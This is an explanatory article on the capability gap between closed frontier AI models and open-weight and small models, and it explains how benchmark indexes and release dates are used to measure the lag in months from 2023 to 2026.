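# The capability gap between frontier, open-weight and small AI models

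## The models being compared

The most capable AI models are closed, meaning that people can use them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. These trail the closed models by some months, and models small enough to run on a laptop or a single graphics card also trail them. The size of each gap matters to people who want cheap or private AI, and to people who want to know how long a dangerous ability will stay with the few companies that reach it first. Those companies set the frontier, which is the highest capability level that any publicly available model has reached by a given date.

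Almost all the models compared here are large language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Many of these models can also read images and operate software.

### How developers build a model, and what "size" means

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and they store what the model learns. The architecture determines how they combine. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, lists Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of a 2024 series from Meta, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule implies that its 405 billion parameters were trained on about 15.6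 trillion tokens. Such figures are most certain for open-weight models. Epoch AI grades its entry for Llama 3.1 405B "confident", its entry for OpenAI's closed GPT-4 "likely" and its entry for GPT-5 "speculative".

Models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training, the developers' term for everything after pre-training, can improve a model considerably by itself. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes K3.1 Pro (October 2026) as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 (July 2026), with much more compute spent on reinforcement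 learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their size is given as two numbers, the total parameters and the active parameters, which are those used for any one token. Total parameters determine how much memory the hardware needs, and active parameters determine roughly how much arithmetic each token takes. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Each token passes through 16 chosen experts out of 896, plus two that all tokens share. K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, a "dense" model that uses every parameter for every token, but it needs only about a quarter of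 the arithmetic per token.

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which loses some precision. K3's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that the download is 1.56 terabytes.

Small models can run on one consumer graphics card, a laptop or a phone, which limits them to roughly 40 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, that many parameters take up 20 gigabytes, not counting working memory, and few consumer cards have much more memory than that.

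### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"The gap" in AI can mean the gap between open-weight and closed models, small and large models, or Chinese and American models. People often mix these up, because in 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, and because "open" suggests a model small enough for a hobbyist to run at home. Individual models show that openness, size and country of origin are only loosely related.

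Kimi K3 is open but not small. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, gpt-oss-20b, one of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, can run on a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's download is about a hundred times that size. GPT-5.4 nano is closed, and OpenAI presents it as the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI offers it only through its API, which lets customers' software send requests to OpenAI's servers. The announcement gives a price of $0.20 per million input tokens but no parameter count, so outsiders can't tell whether nano falls below the 40-billion mark. Amazon's Ergo is American, open and large. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI site, puts it at 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed.

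| Model | Released | Developer's country | Access | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | China | Open-weight | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | United States | Open-weight | 1.1 trillion (55 billion active) |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | China | Closed | About 1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | United States | Closed | Not given |
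| Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind) | April 2026 | United States | Open-weight | 31 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | United States | Open-weight | About 20 billion |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with its nano version comes close to isolating the effect of size, since the two share a developer, a product family and a month of release, and both are closed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, OpenAI reported 75.1% for the full model and 46.3% for nano. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the two scored 57.7% and 52.4%. The gap was 28.8 percentage points on the first test and 5.3 on the second. These results don't show how open-weight models compare with closed ones.

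The popular chart of the best open model against the best closed model is much harder to interpret. In 2023 and for most of 2024, the leading open-weight models were Meta's, so the chart compared American companies with one another. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the leading open models have been mostly Chinese. A change in the open models' trend could come from the choice to publish weights, from differences in chips and money between the two countries, or from both, and the chart alone doesn't show which.

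Some models are also hard to label as Chinese or American. Epoch AI's database lists a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's outputs, a case of distillation. It also includes results for Chinese models from Moonshot and Z.ai that ran on the servers of Together and Fireworks, two American hosting companies.

The term "open" applies to individual models, since the same company may release both open and closed ones. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 two days later without publishing its weights. Alibaba published the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025 but withheld those of Qwen3-Max in September.

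### What open weights give a downloader

"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", though many people use "open source" for both. The Beijing government's headline about Kimi K3, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), is typical. K3 does not meet the definition of open-source AI published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of the AI definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep data private if it cannot lawfully or practically share it, as long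 as the description of the data is complete.

An open-weight release usually contains the model's parameters and the code to run them. Meta set the pattern in February 2023 with the first LLaMA. According to PBS, it published the weights and the "inference" code, which runs the model. Developers mostly keep the training code and data to themselves, and most open-weight providers do not fully reveal their training data, according to Fortune (2026).

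A model's licence can also keep it from being open source, regardless of how much the developer releases. Epoch AI classifies the gpt-oss models as having no restrictions on use, but eMarketer reports that OpenAI released only the final parameters. Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to a standard permissive licence, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The K3 licence goes further, as Willison pointed out, by requiring a separate agreement with Moonshot from any company that sells access to K3 as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Ergo comes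 under Amazon's own licence, which KIberblick judged more generous than its name suggests but still not open source.

These conditions hardly matter to most people who download the model. They can run it on their own machines without an account and without sending their data to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw or change their copy. They can also fine-tune it, and Amazon (2026) sells Ergo on the basis of control over the hardware and customization with the customer's own data. Because they have direct access to the weights, they can also train away the model's refusals.

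Outsiders who have only a model's weights cannot rebuild it from scratch or find out how it came to be as it is. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training code and intermediate versions, they cannot trace where a bias or flaw entered. That seems right, and it affects measurement too, because an outsider who cannot see the training data cannot rule out that it included a test's questions. The Initiative's further claim, that outsiders' contributions shrink to superficial fine-tuning, is too strong. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did substantial work on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and published its own post-trained version, Tülu 3, which Epoch AI lists as a separate model.

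Analysts expect few users to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own hardware because of the cost, Outlook Business reported. Most will rent it from a cloud provider. For them, an open-weight model is much like a closed one, a paid service on someone else's computers, except that several companies can offer the same model, so customers can switch providers without changing models.

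### Releases from GPT-4 to Ergo

The same few releases recur in later comparisons. In the table, dates up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, except the date for Kimi K2, which comes from Willison. The right-hand column lists the leading closed models of the time.

| Date | Release | Closed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, closed) | GPT-4 |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | GPT-4; Claude 2 (Anthropic) |
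| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI); Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | o3 (OpenAI); Grok 4 (xAI) |
| Preview, due to end in mid-July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) in April, then Claude Fable 5 |
| By 17 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Fable 5 |
| 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Claude Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
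| 23 October 2026; weights by 5 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI); Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Astra |

The early open-weight models were trained with much less compute than GPT-4. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest Llama 2 took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about one twenty-sixth of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 405B took more than GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1 took only 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's total. DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 a few months earlier. Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* that Kimi K2 had a trillion total parameters, with only 32 billion active. Moonshot promoted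 it for "agentic" work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools.

Two of the table's 2026 dates are approximate. The date for DeepSeek V4 comes from the investor Tunguz, who put the end of the preview in mid-July. GLM-5.2 was available by 17 June, when *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) included it in a snapshot of test scores.

The choice of release date can shift the measured lag of an open-weight model by up to two weeks. K3 was available only through Moonshot's own platform when it first appeared on 16 July, so for eleven days it was in practice a closed model. K3.1 Pro went on sale through the API on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and TechNode (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, reported the release of its weights on 5 November. The shift can be larger for closed models.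 Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and the release of the version it tested to 16 April 2025.

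## Benchmark indexes and the lag in months since 2023

Calculating the lag from release dates requires deciding which earlier closed model a new open-weight model has matched, and that takes a common scale of ability. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) rarely works for long, because it is usually too hard for one year's models and too easy for those of a year or two later. Two models may also have no benchmark in common. Organisations that measure the lag therefore combine many benchmarks into an index.

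### From test scores to one scale

Several of these indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used the simplest version when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The formula is

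p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), come out as e^(θ − δ), so raising θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI reports ability in points similar to chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A 200-point lead multiplies them by √10, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the stronger model has odds of 10 to 9 and solves it 53% of the time. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek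 V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

CAISI fitted its scale to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to each of five domains, including mathematics and cybersecurity. The scale placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Two of the index's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

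*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, because other models' scores on both sets of benchmarks link them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, takes each model's best score across its settings, and drops any model with fewer than four scores.

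The benchmark scores determine only the models' relative positions. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also refits everything as new results arrive, which can change a model's score even when the model itself hasn't changed. o3 led Kimi K2 by 9.3 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and by 6.7 points in its May 2026 table.

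Any index of this kind treats ability as a single number, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. An open-weight model's lag on an index is also an average, and its lag in a particular field can be quite different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of roughly seven months at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

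### Epoch AI's calculation of May 2026

The most fully described estimate of the lag is the one that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and goes through the period day by day:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. Go back through the history of the frontier and find the last date on which the best model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
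3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the counts over the whole period.

Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling to decide whether a model is "significantly better" in the second step. It draws a new dataset at random from its real benchmark scores, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the index to it. Repeating this many times gives each model a set of slightly different ECI values. Epoch AI then compares the open-weight model with each past frontier model within the same resampled dataset, so that an error that raises or lowers both scores cancels out. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the datasets, it counts as having caught up.

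The average lag was four months. The average score gap on the same day was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since one counts as matching a closed model that beats it in up to 95% of the samples. The rule also makes the lag depend on how noisy the scores are. With fewer or less consistent test results, more pairs of models would be hard to tell apart and the measured lag would shrink.

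Kimi K2.6 shows how much difference the rule can make. The May table lists it with an ECI of 151.60 and a release date of 20 April 2026. It scored above GPT-5 (150.00), which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6's lag runs from 17 November, the last day the frontier was no higher than its score, which makes it 154 days, or about five months.

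Under the 5% rule, K2.6 may also have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was 1.85 points ahead. If so, the lag would be counted from 10 December, the day before GPT-5.2 and its Pro version advanced the frontier, and would be 131 days, or 4.3 months. If K2.6 was also statistically level with both of those models, the lag would be counted from 4 February and would be 75 days. The published intervals for each model are not enough to determine which case applies, because the rule requires the paired samples.

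The lag also grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 28 May, K2.6's strict lag had risen from 154 days to 192. Averaging the lag over days includes this growth, so the average tends to be longer than the lag at release.

### Why 8 points is not four months

An 8-point gap on the index can correspond to quite different gaps in scores, depending on the test. When the stronger model scores 50%, a model 8 index points below it should score about 16% on ARC-AGI and about 35% on WeirdML.

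The gap in points can also be converted into time using the frontier's rate of progress. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 ECI points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals six to nine months. Epoch AI's own count from the same scores, however, gave a lag of four months.

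Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, since the strict version gives six months. The rest probably comes from converting points into months, which assumes the frontier advances in a straight line, while closed models arrive in steps. In Epoch AI's September refit, K2.6 scores 151.0. The fitted trend line passes that level around the end of August 2025, about seven and a half months before K2.6 came out. No closed model exceeded that score until Gemini 3 Pro in November, so counting from actual releases gives five months.

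The six-month estimate is better for comparison with other estimates, because most of them compare scores without any statistical allowance. The four-month estimate is closer to a lower bound. Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers do not always release their best models.

### Looking backward and looking forward

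All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the closed frontier was at a given open-weight model's level. A forward-looking lag measures how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a given closed model.

The two lags can differ a lot even when they involve the same release. In Epoch AI's September table, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, and its tested version came out on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model to exceed that score was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, on 27 January 2026. The lag was 9.4 months measured forward from o3, but 5.7 months measured back from K2.5, because no closed model had reached K2.5's level until GPT-5 in August 2025.

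The forward-looking lag is closer to what a government wants to know when a new closed model shows a dangerous ability, but nobody can measure it for the newest models because no open-weight model has matched them yet. Averaging only the models that have been matched would leave out the longest waits and make recent lags look too short. Backward-looking lags avoid this problem, so they are better for comparing years.

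Both kinds of lag also depend on the release date chosen. The forward-looking lag for o3 would be 13 months instead of 9.4 if counted from its announcement in December 2024.

### The choice of index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes two indexes that people use to measure the lag. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a small set of hard evaluations that changes between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model's October 2026 score on version 4.3.2, which had ten evaluations, while Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* lists nine for version 5.0.1. Its newer Progress Index uses item response theory across its evaluations, much as ECI does.

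In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026), who writes books and a newsletter on language models, used the Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when the open weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days and Ergo's to 177.

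yaroslavvb applied almost the same rule to version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index in June 2026, but included only models that beat every earlier open-weight model. The rule is simple enough to apply by hand to Epoch AI's September table as well. The table below compares the results in months. Its ECI column is that hand calculation, and a dash means that there is no figure.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) | Progress Index v1 (Raschka) |
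|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1.1 | – | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.4 | 9.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1.1 | – | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 5.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8.5 | 2.2 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6.9 | 3.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.7 | – | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | – | – | 2.1 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | – | – | 5.7 |

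The lags from the two indexes differ widely, and neither index always gives the longer one. For DeepSeek-V3, the Intelligence Index lag is almost three times the ECI lag, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro it is only about a quarter of the ECI lag.

Some of the differences depend on a single closed model. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on ECI, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, an expensive variant that OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Without it, the first would be GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and K3's lag on ECI would be 95 days, the same as Raschka's figure. The lag for DeepSeek-R1 depends on whether it only matched the September 2024 preview of o1 or overtook it. Raschka's 130-day lag goes back to the preview's release. On ECI, R1 scores about four points above the preview, and the first closed model ahead of it is the full o1, released in December.

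A small error in a score can also produce a large error in the lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI is 149.2, with a 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2. If it had scored 1.1 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have dropped from 8.5 months to 5.2. A difference of two or three months between models in the table therefore means little by itself.

CAISI provided a third measurement for V4 Pro, using its own choice of tests, and also found it closest to GPT-5, a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's own reported results matched those of models about two months old, which is close to the lag from the Intelligence Index. The longer lag deserves more weight because CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and some of them were private.

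### How the lag has changed

The earliest estimate of the lag was also the longest. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, according to TIME. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

The 16 months are counted from GPT-4's release, and the frontier barely moved in that time. The figure is therefore compatible with the 71 days that Raschka found for the same model, and with Epoch AI's later judgement that Llama 3.1 405B was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, and it scores only 2.6 points higher on ECI. An open-weight model that took 16 months to reach GPT-4 could therefore reach GPT-4o almost immediately afterwards. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about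 one point ahead of GPT-4o on ECI, too little for Epoch AI's method to separate it from Llama.

The lag in months depends on how fast the frontier improves, which affects any comparison of 2024 with later years. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models at the frontier improved by 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. A 7-point gap equals a lag of 14 months at the slower pace and six months at the faster one, so the lag can fall by more than half while open-weight models stay just as far behind in ability.

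The score gap narrowed, widened and then narrowed again. In Epoch AI's September table, the best open-weight model was 12.6 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. The gap was 1.0 point when Llama 3.1 405B came out a year later, and 3.0 points when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. By December 2025, after the release of GPT-5.2 Pro, it had widened to 8.6 points. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5.

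In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and gave it as three months in the headline. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI described its May 2026 estimate of four months as slightly larger, but the difference is weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two methods differ. In October Epoch AI averaged over capability levels, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each one, whereas in May it averaged over days. The October estimate also lacked scores for some recent open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, and Epoch AI thought these missing scores made the latest gap look larger than it was.

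The hand-calculated ECI lags suggest growth, from between one and three and a half months for the three releases of 2024 and early 2025 to about five months or more for the four releases of 2026. However, the early lags make the open-weight models look better than they should, because Llama 3.1 405B arrived when closed models were improving slowly and R1 came only a few weeks after the full version of o1.

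yaroslavvb's series shows the opposite, a fall from a peak of 9.8 months at DeepSeek-V3 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. The peak is the least convincing part of it. It depends on V3 being no better than Claude 3 Opus, which came out in February 2024, whereas on ECI V3 is 6.6 points ahead of Opus. yaroslavvb acknowledges that the index, built around today's hard tests, gives 2023 models very low scores and ranks them unreliably. Models from 2024 may well suffer from a milder version of the same problem. Without the peak, the series shows a short lag in 2026 but much less of a decline.

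Kimi K3 revived the argument over China's lag in July 2026. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Nathan Lambert judged in his newsletter Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3* that much had changed, noting that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The two views are closer than they sound, since K3's ECI lag of 4.7 months falls within Lambert's range but is hardly shorter than the 5.0 months of Kimi K2.6 three months before. In cybersecurity, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

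Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that the gap has really narrowed. Its lag of 64 days is the shortest of the five that Raschka listed, and Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it on the Intelligence Index at launch. Both results come from Artificial Analysis' evaluations, which have given shorter lags than ECI for every 2026 model that can be compared on both. Epoch AI's September table predates K3.1 Pro, so it cannot confirm the narrowing. Ergo, released a month later, was nearly six months behind, but it set no record for open-weight models. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro and 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo's lag shows how far behind the best American open-weight model was, but it is weak evidence of the direction of the overall trend.

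## Held-out tests and everyday use

Many of the scores behind these indexes come from tests whose questions are public. Developers can train models on these questions, deliberately or by accident, so a high score may overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. This matters most when an open-weight model appears to have caught up. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, offer a check on such results. If public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models in particular, those models should trail by more on held-out ones.

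### Private and public tests compared

A 2026 study made this comparison across 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, with about 110 data points. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model reached each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025. The study recorded a lag of 4.3 months for each of those thresholds, dated to January 2025.

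On the private benchmarks, the recent waits are 8 to 10 months. On the public ones they are 4 to 6 months.

These waits are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's average lag of four months. A new open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. Kimi K2.5 passed one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, about ten months after a closed model had, but its own score was less than ten months behind. These waits therefore tend to be longer than lags measured from a model's own score. This affects private and public tests alike, so it cannot explain why the waits on private tests are nearly twice as long.

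On both kinds of test, open-weight models' lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the pattern is less likely to come from a few odd tests. An earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, suggested the same pattern using only WeirdML, a private test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after o1's release, no open-weight model had matched its performance on WeirdML.

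*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on the tests of its period, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 on a newer set. The test sets include public benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, and each comparison uses a single closed model as its reference. In the second period, open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5. The 17-benchmark study has broader evidence, but open-weight models are also taking longer to catch up on its public tests, so private questions can't fully explain the disagreement.

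Several weaknesses of the 17-benchmark study could exaggerate the lag it found on private tests. OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the ARC-AGI tests have exposed questions to closed developers through their APIs. Either could have raised closed models' scores, so that the lag was measured from too early a date. Most benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. The study rejected data points where an untested model might have crossed a threshold sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement on which to reject, and the researchers overruled it in some cases. The study is good evidence that public tests understate the lag, but weaker evidence that they halve it.

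### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier show the same difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, it was about two months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI put it about eight months behind.

CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks and treated two of them as held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. In it, the model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The other was a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The public tests included SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems from GitHub, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

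The table gives CAISI's percentages, with results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from its later assessment. A dash means that CAISI gave no score.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Private | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
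| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, another science test, and on all three mathematics tests. On the two held-out tests it was 16 and 17 points behind. Large gaps were not limited to held-out tests, since V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on a cybersecurity test that CAISI describes as public. But the science and mathematics scores alone would have placed V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 or above it.

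GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's ability scale and V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success on any task. GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds.

The odds ratios on whole benchmarks are smaller than these. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scores 46% and GPT-5.5 scores 79%, which are odds of 0.85 and 3.8, a ratio of 4.4. On SWE-Bench Verified the ratio is only 1.5. A benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models and some that are too hard for both, and including these in the average hides much of the difference on the tasks in between.

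CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern for a model released about two months later. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On the three mathematics tests it scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8%, and three closed models tested alongside it (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) scored between 95% and 100%. These mathematics tests are saturated, so they can no longer separate an open-weight model from the frontier, and including them in an average makes the gap look smaller.

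CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. CAISI's list of benchmarks for GLM-5.2 does not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results, so the change in the gap from eight months to six does not show progress by open-weight models.

### Why open-weight models do worse on held-out tests

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark without showing it the questions. In reinforcement learning, models practise on collections of automatically graded tasks called "environments", and a developer can build or buy environments that closely resemble a well-known test. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies following them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese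 developers to keep up on the tests in the Intelligence Index that environments can mirror.

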